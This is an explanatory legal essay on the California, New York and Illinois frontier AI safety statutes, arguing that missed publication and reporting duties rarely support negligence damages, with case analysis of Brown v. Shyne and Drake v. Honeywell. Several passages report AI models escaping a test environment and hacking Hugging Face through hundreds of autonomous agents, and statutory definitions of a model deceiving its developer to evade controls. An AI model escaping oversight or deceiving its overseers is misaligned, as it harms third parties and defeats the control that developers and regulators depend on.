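# Why breaches of AI publication and transparency duties rarely cause compensable injury

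## The frontier AI statutes and what a claim for damages must prove

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems trained with the largest amounts of computing power, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed closely similar laws on the companies that build them. Each law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with every new model, notify the state of serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about risk. A developer that breaks these rules can owe the state a civil penalty. Whether it must also compensate people who were harmed is left largely to tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. People who sue over a missed publication deadline can seldom prove what tort law requires.

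### Whom the statutes cover

California acted first, after a failed attempt in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put their recommendations into law. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the new bill "very light-touch" and listed the concessions to its opponents: cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits, and raising the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

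New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and the amendments signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act into line with California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's is in force.

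All three use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on a new model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework. But the main penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has reporting duties for which those clauses provide no penalty.

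All this reporting concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

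An event in 2026 showed how much falls below that bar. OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report, helps explain why. The category for loss of control over a model applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition while the bill was pending. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general and a state senator have now introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more strictly, according to CBS News' *California AG,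 state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

### Who enforces them

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency receiving incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
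| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Clause on private lawsuits | None | Creates no private right of action | Creates no private right of action |

Within these limits, the amount depends on the severity of the violation. California's maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can incur it, one with revenue just over $500 million. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the agencies there can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false. New York's new office can write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI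 Models* (2026). Illinois goes further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out this duty as the most significant difference among the three acts.

A private right of action is a person's right to sue for the breach of a statute itself, without having to fit the case into an older kind of claim. The last row of the table shows that New York and Illinois expressly rule one out. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, points out that California has no comparable clause, but this probably matters little. Californian courts look for some sign that the legislature meant to let individuals sue, and SB 53 suggests that it did not. The statute reserves the penalty to the attorney general. The legislature also created a private suit, with attorney's fees, for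 employees whose employer punishes them for reporting dangers or violations, and it could have created one for the injured public but did not.

A New Yorker harmed by a frontier model can still sue under ordinary tort law, as before the RAISE Act, but cannot base the suit on the act alone. Section 1424 of the act, in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly text of the amendment, makes the new duties cumulative with duties under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. Section 5(c) of California's SB 53 and section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same provision. New York's act also lets a large developer argue that some other person or factor is responsible for an alleged injury, which would have little point if nobody could sue for injury.

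### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, is the most important tort here. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends it as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing these models. Other scholars prefer doctrines such as strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if they weren't careless. A negligence claimant must prove five things, and the claim fails if any one of them isn't proved.

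The defendant must have owed the claimant a *duty* of care. This is usually easy to show for physical injury, since people and companies whose conduct creates a risk of bodily harm must generally take reasonable care to avoid it. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty where the loss is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan wants them to extend the duty to such losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

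*Breach* means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. This can be hard to show with AI, because the claimant has to identify what a careful developer would have done differently in a technical process that few outsiders understand. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of breach. When a developer publishes late, however, the date on a web page is enough to prove that it broke the statutory rule.

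*But-for causation* is harder to prove. The court asks whether the claimant would have suffered the same injury if the defendant had done its duty and everything else had stayed the same. If the answer is probably yes, the claim fails, however bad the conduct was. The claimant ordinarily has to prove that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided, although courts shift that burden in some situations. Where the fault is a failure to publish, publication would have prevented the injury only if someone had read the document and acted on it, for example a regulator who ordered a change or a customer who stopped using the model. The claimant has to show that this reader would have acted in time and in a way that spared the claimant.

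Even if a plaintiff proves that the defendant caused a harm, that harm may fall outside the *scope of liability*, which older cases call proximate cause. A defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. This limit keeps defendants from being liable for every harm that follows from a mistake.

Finally, the claimant must prove a *compensable injury*, a loss for which the law awards damages. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, as do the medical bills and lost wages that result from them. Exposure to a risk that never materialized generally does not qualify, nor does anger at a company for breaking the rules. In some other torts, a claimant can win a token sum for the violation of a right alone, but not in negligence, because actual harm is an element of the tort.

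A safety statute can remove one item from this list. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court takes the standard of care from the statute, so the claimant doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. The effect of a violation varies by state. California courts presume a lack of due care, New York courts treat the violation as negligence in itself if the statute imposes a specific duty, and Illinois courts treat it as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut. In all three states, the doctrine helps only with breach, and the claimant must still prove the injury and that the violation caused it. California's rule, in section 669 of its Evidence Code, makes causation a condition of the presumption.

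The same rule also requires that the injury be of the kind the legislature wanted to prevent and that the claimant belong to the group it wanted to protect. A claimant can cite SB 53's findings, which refer to the "protection of the public" and to developers taking due care. A defendant can cite *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that describes the act as a means of generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. If that is the act's main purpose, a missing report mainly harms policymakers, and an injured user is harder to place in the protected group. A court in New York or Illinois might also decline to apply the doctrine because it would allow, through negligence, the private lawsuit that the legislature refused to create. That objection would not prevent a claimant from arguing ordinary negligence without relying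 on the statute.

### Why a penalty needs no victim

The state can seek a civil penalty under SB 53 without showing that a violation harmed anyone. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains the penalty clause, applies when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. The attorney general sues on behalf of the public, which has an interest in companies obeying the rule even when a violation hurts nobody. The law is also meant to prevent events that could kill more than 50 people, so the state must be able to enforce the paperwork requirements before anyone dies.

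Penalties of this type are also common outside AI. California requires companies in the voluntary carbon-offset market to disclose certain information on their websites. Under California's *Health and Safety Code section 44475.3*, a company that fails to do so risks a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, to a total of $500,000. The California Attorney General also announced that a court had ordered the city of Huntington Beach to pay $160,000, and then $50,000 a month from June 2026, until it complied with the state's law on housing plans. The state brought that lawsuit itself, and the penalty did not depend on finding a family that would have had a home if the city had planned on time. Such a family would have been very hard to find.

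Damages are meant to put an injured person, as far as money can, in the position he or she would have been in without the wrong. To award them, a court needs a person who suffered a loss and a connection between that loss and what the defendant did. Because the amount depends on the loss, a small lapse that disables someone can lead to millions in damages, while a flagrant and deliberate violation that hurts nobody leads to none, though it may still bring the maximum penalty. In Illinois, penalties go into a fund that the attorney general's office uses, and an injured person receives no share of them.

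Suppose a large developer in California releases a new model on March 1 and posts its transparency report on March 11. The report is accurate and complete. On March 6, a user follows the model's bad advice about repairing a shelf, and the shelf falls and breaks the user's wrist. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the report was due by the release, so the developer was ten days late and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 does not set a separate penalty for each day, and the delay presumably counts as one violation of modest severity.

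The user has a broken wrist, which is a compensable injury, and can prove the violation from the date on the report, but nothing connects the two. The report covers matters such as the model's languages, its intended uses and the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, and contains nothing about shelves. The developer did not change the model and no agency intervened when the report appeared, so there is little reason to think that anyone would have acted if it had appeared ten days earlier. The claim would also face a problem of scope, since a broken wrist is remote from the mass-casualty events that SB 53 addresses. The user may have a better claim about the advice itself if the developer trained or tested the model carelessly, but the date of the report would be irrelevant to that claim.

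## Which duties concern information and which concern conduct

Statutes that require transparency reports also order large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The reporting requirement is an *informational duty*, a duty to publish, report, file or speak truthfully. It can prevent harm only through an *intermediary*, someone who acts on the information. The requirement to follow a framework can impose a *conduct duty*, a duty to do or refrain from something that affects the risk itself, such as testing a model or restricting access to it. A conduct duty can prevent harm even if no outsider reads anything, and a developer that skips a safeguard may make its model more dangerous.

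The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, alleges breaches of both kinds of duty. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about how secure and closely monitored its testing was. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves. A sound testing environment would have contained the agents, whereas an honest announcement that the environment was unsound would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had read it and then either made OpenAI stop or strengthened Hugging Face's defenses in time.

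The table applies this distinction to California's section 22757.12 and its companion provisions, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois act. The table omits the prefix 22757 from California's section numbers. The last column lists people who could suffer a loss because of a breach, assuming they could prove everything else.

| Provision | What it orders | Type | Who could be hurt by a breach |
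|---|---|---|---|
| CA .12(a); NY 1421(1); IL 10(a) | Write and publish a frontier AI framework | Informational | People whom a reader of the framework would have protected |
| Same provisions | Implement and comply with the framework | Conduct, for most promises | People exposed to the risk that the skipped test or safeguard addressed |
| CA .12(b); NY 1421(2); IL 10(b) | Review the framework yearly; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Mixed | People whom a new safeguard, or a reader's objection, would have protected |
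| CA .12(c); NY 1421(3); IL 10(c) | Publish a transparency report with each new model | Informational | Users who would have avoided or limited a risky use |
| CA .12(d); NY 1422(2); IL 10(e) | Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Informational | People whom the state would have protected |
| CA .12(e); NY 1421(4); IL 10(f) | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Informational | People who relied on the statement, or whom others endangered by relying on it |
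| CA .13(c); NY 1422(3); IL 15(c) | Report critical safety incidents | Informational | Later victims of the same danger |
| NY 1428; IL 18 | File a disclosure statement before operating | Informational, in the form of a conduct rule | Hardly anyone |
| IL 10(d) | Hire an independent auditor every year | Mixed | People whom a correction after the audit would have protected |
| CA Labor Code 1107.1; IL 20 | Do not silence or punish whistleblowers | Conduct toward employees | The employee |

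### The four verbs

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework. New York and Illinois use the same four verbs.

Writing a framework does not by itself change anything outside the document, although the employees who draft it may notice a danger they had overlooked. Publishing it lets outsiders read it. If a developer follows an excellent framework but forgets to publish it, the omission does not make its models any less safe.

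The other two verbs concern what the developer does. Implementing a framework means setting up what it describes, for example by hiring people to run the tests and giving someone the authority to stop a release. Complying with it means following it each time it applies. The penalty clauses mention only a failure to comply, but a developer that never set up a promised test will fail to comply as soon as it releases a model without that test.

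Suppose a developer's framework promises that two employees must approve any access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. The developer drops this rule to save time. A thief then copies the weights with a single stolen password and uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital still has a lot to prove, including that requiring a second approval would have stopped the thief. But it does not need to identify a regulator or customer who would have read a disclosure, because any protection from the rule would have come at the moment of the theft.

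Complying with a framework can also involve only passing on information. A framework must cover ten subjects, ranging from cybersecurity to the use of outside evaluators, and under one of them a developer might promise to send its test results to a government institute. If the developer doesn't send them, it has departed from its framework and risks a penalty, but anyone who sues over it has to argue about what the institute would have done with the results. Whether a duty concerns information or conduct therefore depends on the particular promise as well as on the verb that states the duty.

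Evaluation duties are harder to classify. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen produces information, which makes nobody safer until someone acts on a bad result. Unlike with a published report, the person who has to act works for the developer, which controls the model and can withhold its release. A framework may also settle the response in advance by barring release until certain safeguards are in place. Evaluation duties therefore belong with conduct, although a claimant must still show what the developer would have done with the result.

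The act also turns only some of a company's rules into legal duties. In its complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" before the hack. Section 22757.12(a) covers those policies if they were part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, but not if they were only rules for its staff. The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Nuisance law can apply to dangerous testing regardless of what the company had promised.

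### No separate duty to evaluate

None of the three acts requires a developer to run a particular test before releasing a model. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The transparency report must summarize the assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" that framework. The confidential summaries for the state cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. The acts list the dangers that count as catastrophic, but they do not prescribe a testing method or a result that would bar release. A developer has a duty under these acts to evaluate a model only if it promised an evaluation in its framework.

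Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without testing whether the models can help with biological weapons. Company A had promised to run that test with outside experts before every release, while Company B had promised to "consider appropriate evaluations". Company A has violated the statute and may owe a penalty. Company B probably has not, although it behaved no better and its model may do the same harm.

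The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticizes this feature in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large company from declaring, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that had promised more could drop the commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI also points out that the act does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

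ARI is right that the act sets no minimum quality for a developer's promises, but it probably overstates the point with its example of a page announcing that the company has no protocols. The acts define a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which such a page would lack, and the penalty clauses apply when a developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. New York's wording is stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. An attorney general could therefore seek a penalty for an empty framework, but would find it much harder to attack a thin one. A plan for a manager to read about each model's capabilities and decide whether there is cause for concern is still a protocol, and no provision requires it to be good enough.

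New York's new office could probably fix only part of this. The legislature allowed it to write rules implementing the act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office might make a company explain why it runs so few tests, but the office would have trouble prescribing the tests themselves.

A developer can abandon a promise by changing its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The justification does not have to be persuasive. The change can also take effect before it is published, so for up to a month the public may be reading a framework that the developer no longer follows. But a later change should not excuse an earlier breach, such as releasing a model without a test that the framework required at the time.

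This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises few and vague. Even fairly specific promises can leave room for argument, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI had to apply certain safeguards to its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The incentive is somewhat weaker because the acts preserve duties under other law, so Company B still owes ordinary reasonable care. Its vague promise may save it from a penalty but doesn't make skipping the test reasonable, and a claimant can use competitors' frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does. New York's legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, which helps such a claimant a little.

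### Reports and statements

The duty to publish a transparency report concerns only information. A user might act on some of the report's required contents, such as restrictions on the model's use, but few people could protect themselves with the release date or the developer's web address. Large developers must also summarize the results of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Illinois calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check the claims more easily, which makes scrutiny more likely but doesn't change the models.

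From January 1, 2027, Illinois requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it made under its framework, but it does not require the developer to have a framework until 2028. In practice, a large developer subject to California's act must already have one.

The yearly review of the framework is partly a duty of conduct, since the developer has to compare the document with the models it now builds. But the developer only has to update the framework "as appropriate". A skipped review matters to an injured person only if a proper review would have led to a new safeguard.

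Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another schedule. California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to it. The summaries are confidential, so government officials are practically the only intermediaries who could act on them. Neither New York's act nor Illinois's expressly allows the receiving agency to stop a model because of what a summary contains.

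Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Of all the informational duties, this one can most directly prevent an injury, because the recipient's job is to intervene.

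The ordinary report contains little more than the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies. The reporting provisions do not require the developer to contain the incident. Whether it must do so depends on what it promised in its framework about responding to incidents. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident also require that harm has already happened, so a report on one of those can protect only later victims. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

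The ban on false statements also concerns information, even though it forbids an act. It covers developers' statements about catastrophic risk, about how they manage that risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

A false statement can lead people into danger when silence might not. A water company might connect a model to its control systems because the developer falsely claimed to have tested it against sabotage. For the claim to cause harm, though, someone at the company has to believe it and act on it.

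The first version of the RAISE bill, which the New York Legislature printed in 2025 as A. 6453, also banned misleading omissions if the developer made them knowingly. The present text does not mention omissions, so a developer that leaves out a bad test result violates this ban only if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The developer may also violate the duty to summarize its results.

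### Disclosure statements, audits and whistleblowers

New York's disclosure statement contains only identifying details, but the requirement to file it resembles a conduct rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. Illinois has the same rule.

New York requires developers to renew their statements every two years. Suppose a developer forgets to do so and its model then injures someone in Buffalo. If the developer had obeyed the ban on operating without a statement, the model would not have been available there and the injury would not have happened. On a literal reading of the ban, the claimant has proved but-for causation.

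A court would probably reject this argument. The developer would have complied by filing the form rather than leaving New York, and the model would have behaved the same with the form on file. The injury also falls outside the scope of liability, because the state collects names and addresses to know whom it is dealing with, and a missing address does not make a model more dangerous. Similarly, courts have generally held that an expired driver's license does not by itself make a careful driver liable for a crash.

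Illinois's annual audit requirement concerns both conduct and information. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire a third party with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. Expecting an audit may itself deter a company from skipping tests.

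The audit, though, produces a report that assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework section, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, but the act does not require it to adopt the recommendations. If someone is hurt because the developer skipped a safeguard, the better claim concerns the safeguard. A missing audit would matter only if the auditor would have found the problem and the developer would have fixed it in time.

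The Illinois audit also addresses only half of ARI's criticism of the California model. ARI complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor can supply that verification. But as Levi and colleagues describe it, the audit checks compliance, much of it with a framework the developer wrote for itself, so a company that promised little and did little could pass.

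Whistleblower protection is the exception among these duties, because in California its breach gives someone a private claim. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or certain people within the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee fired for such a report loses wages, an ordinary compensable loss that the firing directly caused. The act also makes causation easier to prove. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

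Whistleblowers have weaker protection in Illinois and New York. Illinois protects the same group of employees, but its act creates no private right of action and does not list retaliation among the violations that lead to the main penalties. An employee would probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the General Assembly left in place. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. A. 6453 had one, which would have let the attorney general seek up to $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation, to be paid to the employee.

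California's claim belongs to the employee, not the public. If a developer silences an engineer who knew that a safeguard had failed, and the failure later injures a user, the user must prove whom the engineer would have told and what that person would have done.

### The conduct rules that were dropped

New York almost adopted a conduct rule that did not depend on the developer's own promises. A. 6453 would have barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct. Before deploying a model, developers would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. ARI describes both the safeguards requirement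 and the ban as part of the bill that passed. The amendments of March 2026 removed both.

A person injured in such a disaster would not have needed an intermediary to link the injury to the breach, because a developer that obeyed the ban would have kept the model off the market or made it safer first. If a criminal used a model to hurt people, the bill attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the criminal to inflict it.

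It is debatable how much injured people lost when this ban disappeared. The amended act leaves negligence law alone, and a jury in a negligence case would have had to decide much the same question with or without the ban, namely whether the release was unreasonable. The state lost more. Under A. 6453, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which the present act does not mention. The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million. Under A. 6453, it was 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion.

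California had already rejected conduct rules in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* that the bill would have required companies to test large models to make sure they don't harm people. The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent very serious harms, and that the attorney general could act against those whose technology caused a catastrophe. One draft in the California Legislature would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for certain customers.

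SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down. The version of SB 53 that a California Assembly committee analyzed in 2025 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but not to have that ability. The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only". The final act's list of what a transparency report must contain does not include even this disclosure.

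Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry and lost provisions on safety and liability. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced it in July 2025 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A defendant could cite this history to argue that the legislature wanted to inform the public, not to set safety standards. That argument is strong against reading a duty to test into the act but weak against enforcing a developer's own promises, because the act expressly requires developers to comply with their frameworks.

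California may now return to direct limits on development. On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would apply to the five fastest-moving labs. It would cap the share of computing power they devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The labs would also publish monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how much computing power goes to safety work. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package introduced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI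 and emergency shutdown plans.

The cap and the waiting period would be conduct duties, and the monthly reports would be an information duty. But even a breach of the cap would not guarantee damages. If a lab exceeded the cap and the resulting model injured someone, the claimant would have to show that, had the lab stayed within the cap, it would have built a less dangerous model or built the same one too late to cause the injury.

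## The view that failing to publish injures no one

The simplest argument against damages for breach of an informational duty is that the breach does not change the model. A lab that exceeds a cap on computing power may build a model it would not otherwise have had, but a lab that fails to post a transparency report has the same model either way. The model gives the same answers, the same filters block the same requests, and the same people use it for the same purposes. If it injures someone, it would have injured that person just as badly had the report been published. The claim therefore fails the but-for test, however serious the injury and however deliberate the omission.

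The argument is even stronger for documents that the public never sees. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Starting in 2027, the public gets an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. A person injured by a model could not have read the incident report even if the developer had filed it on time.

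Judges worked out this reasoning long before AI, in cases about people who did something without the license that the law required.

### A chiropractor without a license

The best-known of these cases is the New York Court of Appeals' *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). In March 1923 Clara Brown, who was about 46, went to Francis Shyne, a chiropractor in Utica, with laryngitis. Chiropractors held that most diseases came from misaligned vertebrae pressing on nerves, and Shyne treated her throat by pushing on her spine. Brown testified that during the ninth treatment he twisted her head violently one way and then back. Her arms and legs soon went numb, she spent fifteen weeks in bed, and she remained partly paralyzed. Shyne had no license to practice medicine, so treating her was a misdemeanor.

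Brown sued for negligence and presented evidence that the treatment did not follow accepted practice. The trial judge then let her add the lack of a license to her complaint and told the jurors they could treat this violation as "some evidence, more or less cogent, of negligence". They awarded her $10,000. An intermediate court upheld the award, but the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed it by four votes to two and ordered a new trial.

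Judge Irving Lehman wrote for the majority that a license "confers no additional skill upon the practitioner". A licensed practitioner who twisted Brown's neck in the same way would have paralyzed her too. She could recover if Shyne injured her because he lacked the skill or care of a qualified practitioner, but his lack of a license added nothing to that negligence claim. Lehman wrote that a skilled practitioner who works without a license commits an offense against the state but "no private wrong".

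Lehman conceded that Shyne would not have been treating anyone if he had obeyed the law. But the legislature had wanted to protect patients from unskilled and careless treatment, not from treatment as such. Lehman therefore compared what happened to Brown with what competent treatment would have done to her, rather than with what would have happened if Shyne had not treated her.

Brown's lawyers also argued that the missing license at least suggested a lack of skill. Lehman answered that a violation is evidence of negligence only if the two have a "logical connection". The jurors had heard direct evidence about Shyne's training and what he did to Brown's neck, and they could learn nothing more about either from his lack of a certificate.

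Judge Frederick Crane dissented. He found it strange that the courts should judge Shyne by the standard of a licensed physician when the law forbade him to practice, since this gave him a protection that the legislature had denied him. Patients cannot assess a doctor's learning themselves and depend on the state's examination to do it. The legislature had passed the licensing law to prevent exactly this kind of injury. Crane would have gone further than the trial judge and held Shyne liable without other proof of negligence, once it was clear that the treatment had caused the paralysis.

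Crane's argument is stronger than Lehman's on one point. A medical license keeps out people who cannot pass the examination, and if Shyne would have failed it, the law would have kept him from treating Brown. One of Shyne's chief experts testified that adjusting the spine could cure smallpox, diphtheria and cancer of the stomach, which gives reason to doubt that practitioners of Shyne's school would have done well on the examination. Lehman does not consider this possibility when he compares Shyne to a careless but licensed practitioner.

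New York's legislature later sided with Crane on medicine. Under section 4504(d) of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules, practicing medicine without authorization is now prima facie evidence of negligence, which means it is enough to prove negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. The patient must still prove that the treatment caused the injury. Brown would have had an easier case today, but because the change covers only medicine, lawyers can still apply Lehman's reasoning to other licenses and filings.

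### A missing disclosure statement

*Brown* gives a court good grounds to reject the claim of the person in Buffalo who was injured by a model after its developer forgot to renew its disclosure statement. Although the developer should not have been operating its model in New York, just as Shyne should not have been practicing, a court following Lehman would compare the developer with one that had filed its form and offered New Yorkers the same model.

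Even the dissent in *Brown* would not help a plaintiff much. Crane wanted the missing license to count because the state grants a license only after examining the applicant. He accepted that an owner's failure to register a car has nothing to do with a later collision. A disclosure statement is much closer to a car registration than to a medical license, since a developer can file one without showing that its models are safe. All six judges who took part in the case would probably have dismissed a claim that rested only on a missing disclosure statement.

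The same reasoning applies to the user who broke a wrist on March 6, five days before the developer posted an overdue transparency report. Because the report was due by the release, the user can argue that a law-abiding developer would have held the model back until March 11, so the model would not have given bad advice about shelves on March 6. But the developer could also have complied by posting the finished report on March 1. The legislature wanted people to have the report when they got the model, not to keep models off the market for its own sake.

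The case would be different if the developer could not have posted the report on March 1 because it had not yet run the tests its framework promised. Obeying the law would then have required running the tests as well as uploading a file. If the tests had anything to do with the injury, the user's real complaint would be that the developer skipped them.

### Companies that did not report dangerous products

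Nobody would have acted differently on learning that Shyne had a license number. By contrast, a safety regulator exists to act on the reports it receives. Under section 15(b) of the federal Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns its product may have a seriously dangerous defect must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission. After a hearing, the Commission can order the company to warn the public and to repair, replace or refund the product. The closest equivalent in the AI statutes is the duty to report critical safety incidents.

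Vicki Lynn Drake was hurt when a propane water heater exploded. She blamed a control knob designed by Honeywell, and alleged that Honeywell had known about the defect and kept it from the Commission. If Honeywell had reported the defect, she argued, someone would have fixed the heater or taken it off the market before it injured her. She relied on section 23(a) of the act, which lets people sue a company that injures them by knowingly breaking a product safety rule or "any other rule or order" issued by the Commission.

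In *Drake v. Honeywell, Inc.* (1986), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, rejected this claim. Most of the opinion concerns the text of the statute. Section 23(a) allows suits over violations of the Commission's rules and orders but not over violations of the act itself, and the duty to report comes from the act. The court admitted that the Commission's reporting rules were "rules" in the ordinary sense, but they only explained what the act already required and had no legal force of their own. Letting Drake sue over them would in effect let her sue over the act, which Congress had not allowed.

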